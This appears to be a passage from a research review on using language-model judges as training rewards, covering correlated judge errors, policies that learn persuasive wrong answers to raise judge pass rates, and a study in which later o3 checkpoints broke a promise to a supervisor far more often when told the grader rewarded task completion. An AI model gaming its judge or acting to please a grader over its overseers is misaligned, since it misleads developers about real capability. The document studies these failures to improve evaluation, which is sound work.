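| Judge | Agreement | Gold standard's final scores for the policies |
|---|---|---|
| 14B, scores immediately | 87.8 | Low |
| 14B, scores immediately, with rubrics written by the gold standard | 89.7 | Low |
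| 8B, learned to reason by reinforcement learning alone | 86.0 | Low |
| 4B, copied the gold standard's reasoning | 85.9 | High |
| 8B, copied the gold standard's reasoning | 89.3 | High |

A judge's agreement with the gold standard on existing answers did not predict its effect in training. The third and fourth judges agreed with the gold standard almost equally well but had opposite effects. Judges that learned by copying shorter reasoning also produced policies that the gold standard rated lower on average.

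Liu and colleagues conclude that access to the gold standard's reasoning was essential, and that finer-grained supervision can be critical. They mean supervision of the judge, which learned how to reach a score as well as what the score should be. The experiment did not test labels for parts of the policy's answers. The rubrics were the closest thing to such labels, and they raised the judge's agreement but did not prevent the collapse.

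It is also unclear what the finer supervision achieved, since the policy earned its high scores with misleading text. Copying the gold standard's reasoning may have given the training judge the same weaknesses, so that text that fooled one also fooled the other. Alternatively, a judge that reasons well may resist crude tricks, so the policy has to find one that also works on stronger models. The policy's success against GPT-4.1, whose reasoning the training judge had not copied, fits the second explanation somewhat better. Under either explanation, the gold standard's scores revealed when a policy had exploited the poorer judges but not when it had exploited the better ones.

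### Nine judges and two votes

Models from different companies make many of the same mistakes. Kohli had nine judges from seven model families decide whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. The correct label for each of the 1,000 items was the one that most of 100 people had chosen. Across all pairs of judges, the correlation φ between their errors averaged 0.391, where 1 means that two judges were wrong on exactly the same items and 0 means that their errors were unrelated.

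Averaging *k* independent judges divides the variance of their errors by *k*. If the errors are correlated, the variance falls only to (1 + (k − 1)φ)/k of a single judge's. The number of independent judges that would reduce it equally is therefore

effective votes = k / (1 + (k − 1)φ) = 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.391) ≈ 2.2

As *k* grows, this approaches 1/φ, or about 2.6, so no number of similarly correlated judges would equal three independent votes.

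All nine judges were wrong on 51 items, whereas independent errors would have produced fewer than one. When all nine agreed, they were wrong 9.1% of the time, compared with about 0.02% if their errors had been independent. More sophisticated ways of combining the votes closed at most 11% of the gap between the panel's accuracy and that of independent judges.

Choosing an evaluator from another company may not help much. The average correlation between judges was about 0.39 across model families and 0.44 within them, and each of the three most correlated pairs combined judges from different families. Asking the judges to reason before answering raised the average correlation to 0.456.

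Some of these shared errors may only reflect ambiguous items. But the panel was still worth just 2.7 votes on items where at least 80% of people agreed, and 2.0 on a task of choosing the better of two answers. Kohli did not test judges on long answers. The estimate also comes from ordinary text, not text from a policy that has learned what a judge wrongly accepts.

### Persuasive wrong answers

Zhou (2026), in *More Convincing, Not More Correct*, measured how training affects shared errors. Qwen3-4B answered school mathematics problems, judged its own answers without a reference, and trained with DPO on pairs of accepted and rejected answers. Zhou measured true accuracy with a hidden answer key. The judge's pass rate rose from 72% to 94%, while accuracy stayed at about 20%. When Zhou rewarded matches with the answer key instead, accuracy rose by 3 points and the gap between the judge's pass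 rate and accuracy did not widen.

Other judges then scored the same answers:

| Judge | False acceptance before training | After | J before | J after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 4B (the training judge) | 65% | 91% | 0.31 | 0.06 |
| Qwen3 14B | 57% | 77% | 0.38 | 0.17 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 76% | 92% | 0.21 | 0.05 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 48% | 57% | 0.27 | 0.08 |
| Qwen 4B, Gemma and Llama, all must accept | 44% | 55% | 0.31 | 0.09 |

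Every judge became much worse at telling right answers from wrong ones, although only the first was used in training. These figures come from the mildest of three runs. Across all three, the unanimous panel accepted an average of 65% of wrong answers after training.

Using the panel as the training reward raised its false acceptance rate from 41% to 73%. The larger Qwen judge had no part in that reward, but the share of wrong answers it accepted also rose, from 56% to 85%.

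The possible damage depends on how often the policy is wrong. The gap between the judge's pass rate and the true accuracy is

gap = (1 − accuracy) × false acceptance rate − accuracy × false rejection rate

so it can never exceed 1 − accuracy. Zhou deliberately kept accuracy low by having the policy answer in a format that suppressed its reasoning, which left room for a gap of 80 points. When the policy could reason freely, it was right 84% of the time, and the gap after training was only 9 points. The effect also varied by chance. With a Gemma model as both policy and judge, it appeared in three of five runs.

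In *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?*, Wang (2026) found a similar pattern with separate, fixed judges. Across 12 pairings of small policies and judges, no policy's average accuracy on new problems rose by more than 4 points at any check. The judge's acceptance rate, however, rose in all 11 pairings where Wang recorded it. With a 3-billion-parameter Qwen judge, for example, acceptance of the smaller policy's answers rose from 57% to 91% while its accuracy fell from 33% to 25%.

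In a control that used an answer key as the reward, the 1.5-billion-parameter policy's accuracy rose by 5.4 points, so that policy could have learned from a correct judge. The 0.5-billion-parameter policy gained only 2.2 points, which is within the margin of error. Judge error therefore cannot fully explain why the smaller policy failed to improve, although the weakest judges drove its accuracy down to 9% and 2%.

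Wang also tested whether wrong answers that had fooled Qwen judges would fool a Llama judge. Those that had fooled the weakest Qwen judge fooled the Llama judge hardly more often than ordinary wrong answers did, but those that had fooled the two larger Qwen judges partly transferred. This resembles the gold-standard result, where exploits of the better judges also fooled the evaluator. The evidence is weak, though, because a few of the transferred answers were correct and the scoring program had misread them.

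### Behaviour that depends on the grader

Even an evaluator that makes no mistakes can overrate a policy. As long as the grader rewards the intended behaviour, a model that does what its developers want will behave identically to one that does whatever it thinks the grader rewards, so the two will get the same scores.

In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), from Apollo Research and OpenAI, separated the two by changing what a model believed. They trained two copies of each model on invented documents. One copy's documents described a grader that rewarded finishing the task no matter what and OpenAI leaders who wanted honesty. The other copy's documents described the reverse. Each copy then got a coding task that required a certain tool, and had to promise a supervisor not to use it.

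The models were saved versions of OpenAI's o3 from a training run without safety training. The table shows how often each broke its promise:

| Version | Grader said to reward finishing the task | Grader said to reward honesty | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

Later versions also sided more with the grader, on average over 14 sets of tasks, when the disagreement was about trivial matters of coding style. When the documents instead described a conflict between users and OpenAI's leadership, the results changed comparatively little during training. The trend toward the grader was clear on two of the four main sets of tasks and mixed on the other two.

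This evidence comes from a single training run, and the documents may have affected the models in unintended ways. Højmark and colleagues checked the method on models they had trained to please a known party. The method usually identified the right party, but for the model trained to please users, its results slightly favored the grader on three of four sets of tasks.

If a policy like the late version of o3 performs well on a test that it recognises as graded, the score is weak evidence of how it will behave elsewhere. Even with a more accurate evaluator, the test would have to vary what the policy believes about the grading.

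### What a sound test needs

The labels that decide whether a policy has improved should come from outside the judge's model family, and preferably not from a language model. An answer key or a program's actual output is best. The panel of three frontier models that checked the rubric judges was a practical compromise. People can also be unreliable judges. Zhou cites earlier work in which training on human feedback taught models to mislead human evaluators, so human checkers need the sources and the time to verify claims.

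The judge's error rates also have to be measured on the policy's current outputs. Gupta and Joshi recommend reporting both rates at the start and end of training, with a trusted reward alongside the judge's. In one study they summarise, a judge without reference answers accepted 32% of the wrong answers from weak models and 83% of the wrong answers from strong ones. A human audit of the judge need not be large. If people check 200 accepted answers and find 30% of them wrong, the margin of error is about 6 percentage points.

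Breaking the results down by kind of question takes more answers, because 20 of each kind would give a margin of error of about 20 points. But averages can hide large failures on some questions. The same judge rejected 49% of correct answers to the hardest quarter of problems and 0.6% of correct answers to the easiest quarter. In another study in the survey, models trained on their own majority votes lost the ability to solve 21.6% of problems and learned to solve only 0.7%, while their average accuracy stayed flat or rose.

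A real improvement may also have little to do with the judge. Gupta and Joshi describe an experiment in which random rewards raised one Qwen model's score on a mathematics benchmark by 21.4 points, compared with 29.1 points for correct rewards. Researchers still disagree about the cause, and one suggestion is that the model had already seen the benchmark's problems. Repeating the training with random rewards, on more than one family of models, would reveal such cases.

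The measured improvement also depends on how the policy produces its answers. After 50 steps, the score of Wang's 1.5-billion-parameter policy had risen by 23 points when it sampled its answers at random, but by only 3.5 points when it always chose the most likely next word. The policy had mostly become more consistent in giving answers it was already likely to give.

### Where no answer key exists

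Creative writing, medical advice and most everyday requests have no answer key, and human experts cannot label every answer that a policy writes during training, so the realistic alternative to a strong judge is often a weaker one. The strong judge was clearly better in the rubric experiments, and in Wang's experiments the larger judge in each family accepted fewer of the policy's wrong answers by the end. Gupta and Joshi also note that a judge that worked through checklists trained better policies than specialised reward models did, even though it was less accurate on a standard benchmark.

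A judge's procedure can matter more than its size. Zhou's 4-billion-parameter judge accepted 72% of the policy's wrong answers when told to recompute the solution before giving a verdict, but only 1.2% when it had to write down its own final answer before comparing the two. A judge that strictly follows the second procedure can accept a wrong answer only if its own answer is also wrong, and this judge could solve 93% of the problems.

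The method depends on the judge's ability to do the task. Zhou had judges pick the best of 16 attempts at writing a program and measured how far the pass rate reported by the judge exceeded the true one. Having the judge commit to a solution first cut this excess from 38 to 23 points for an 8-billion-parameter judge, but raised it from 59 to 64 points for a 1.7-billion-parameter judge. The method also requires answers that the judge can compare exactly, which essays and medical advice do not provide.

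For such tasks, a strong judge could label most answers while people check a small share. Which answers they check may matter as much as how many. Gupta and Joshi summarise a study in which models trained on correct labels for 20% of the problems and on their own labels for the rest. The correct labels prevented a collapse when the researchers targeted particular problems, but not when they picked problems at random.
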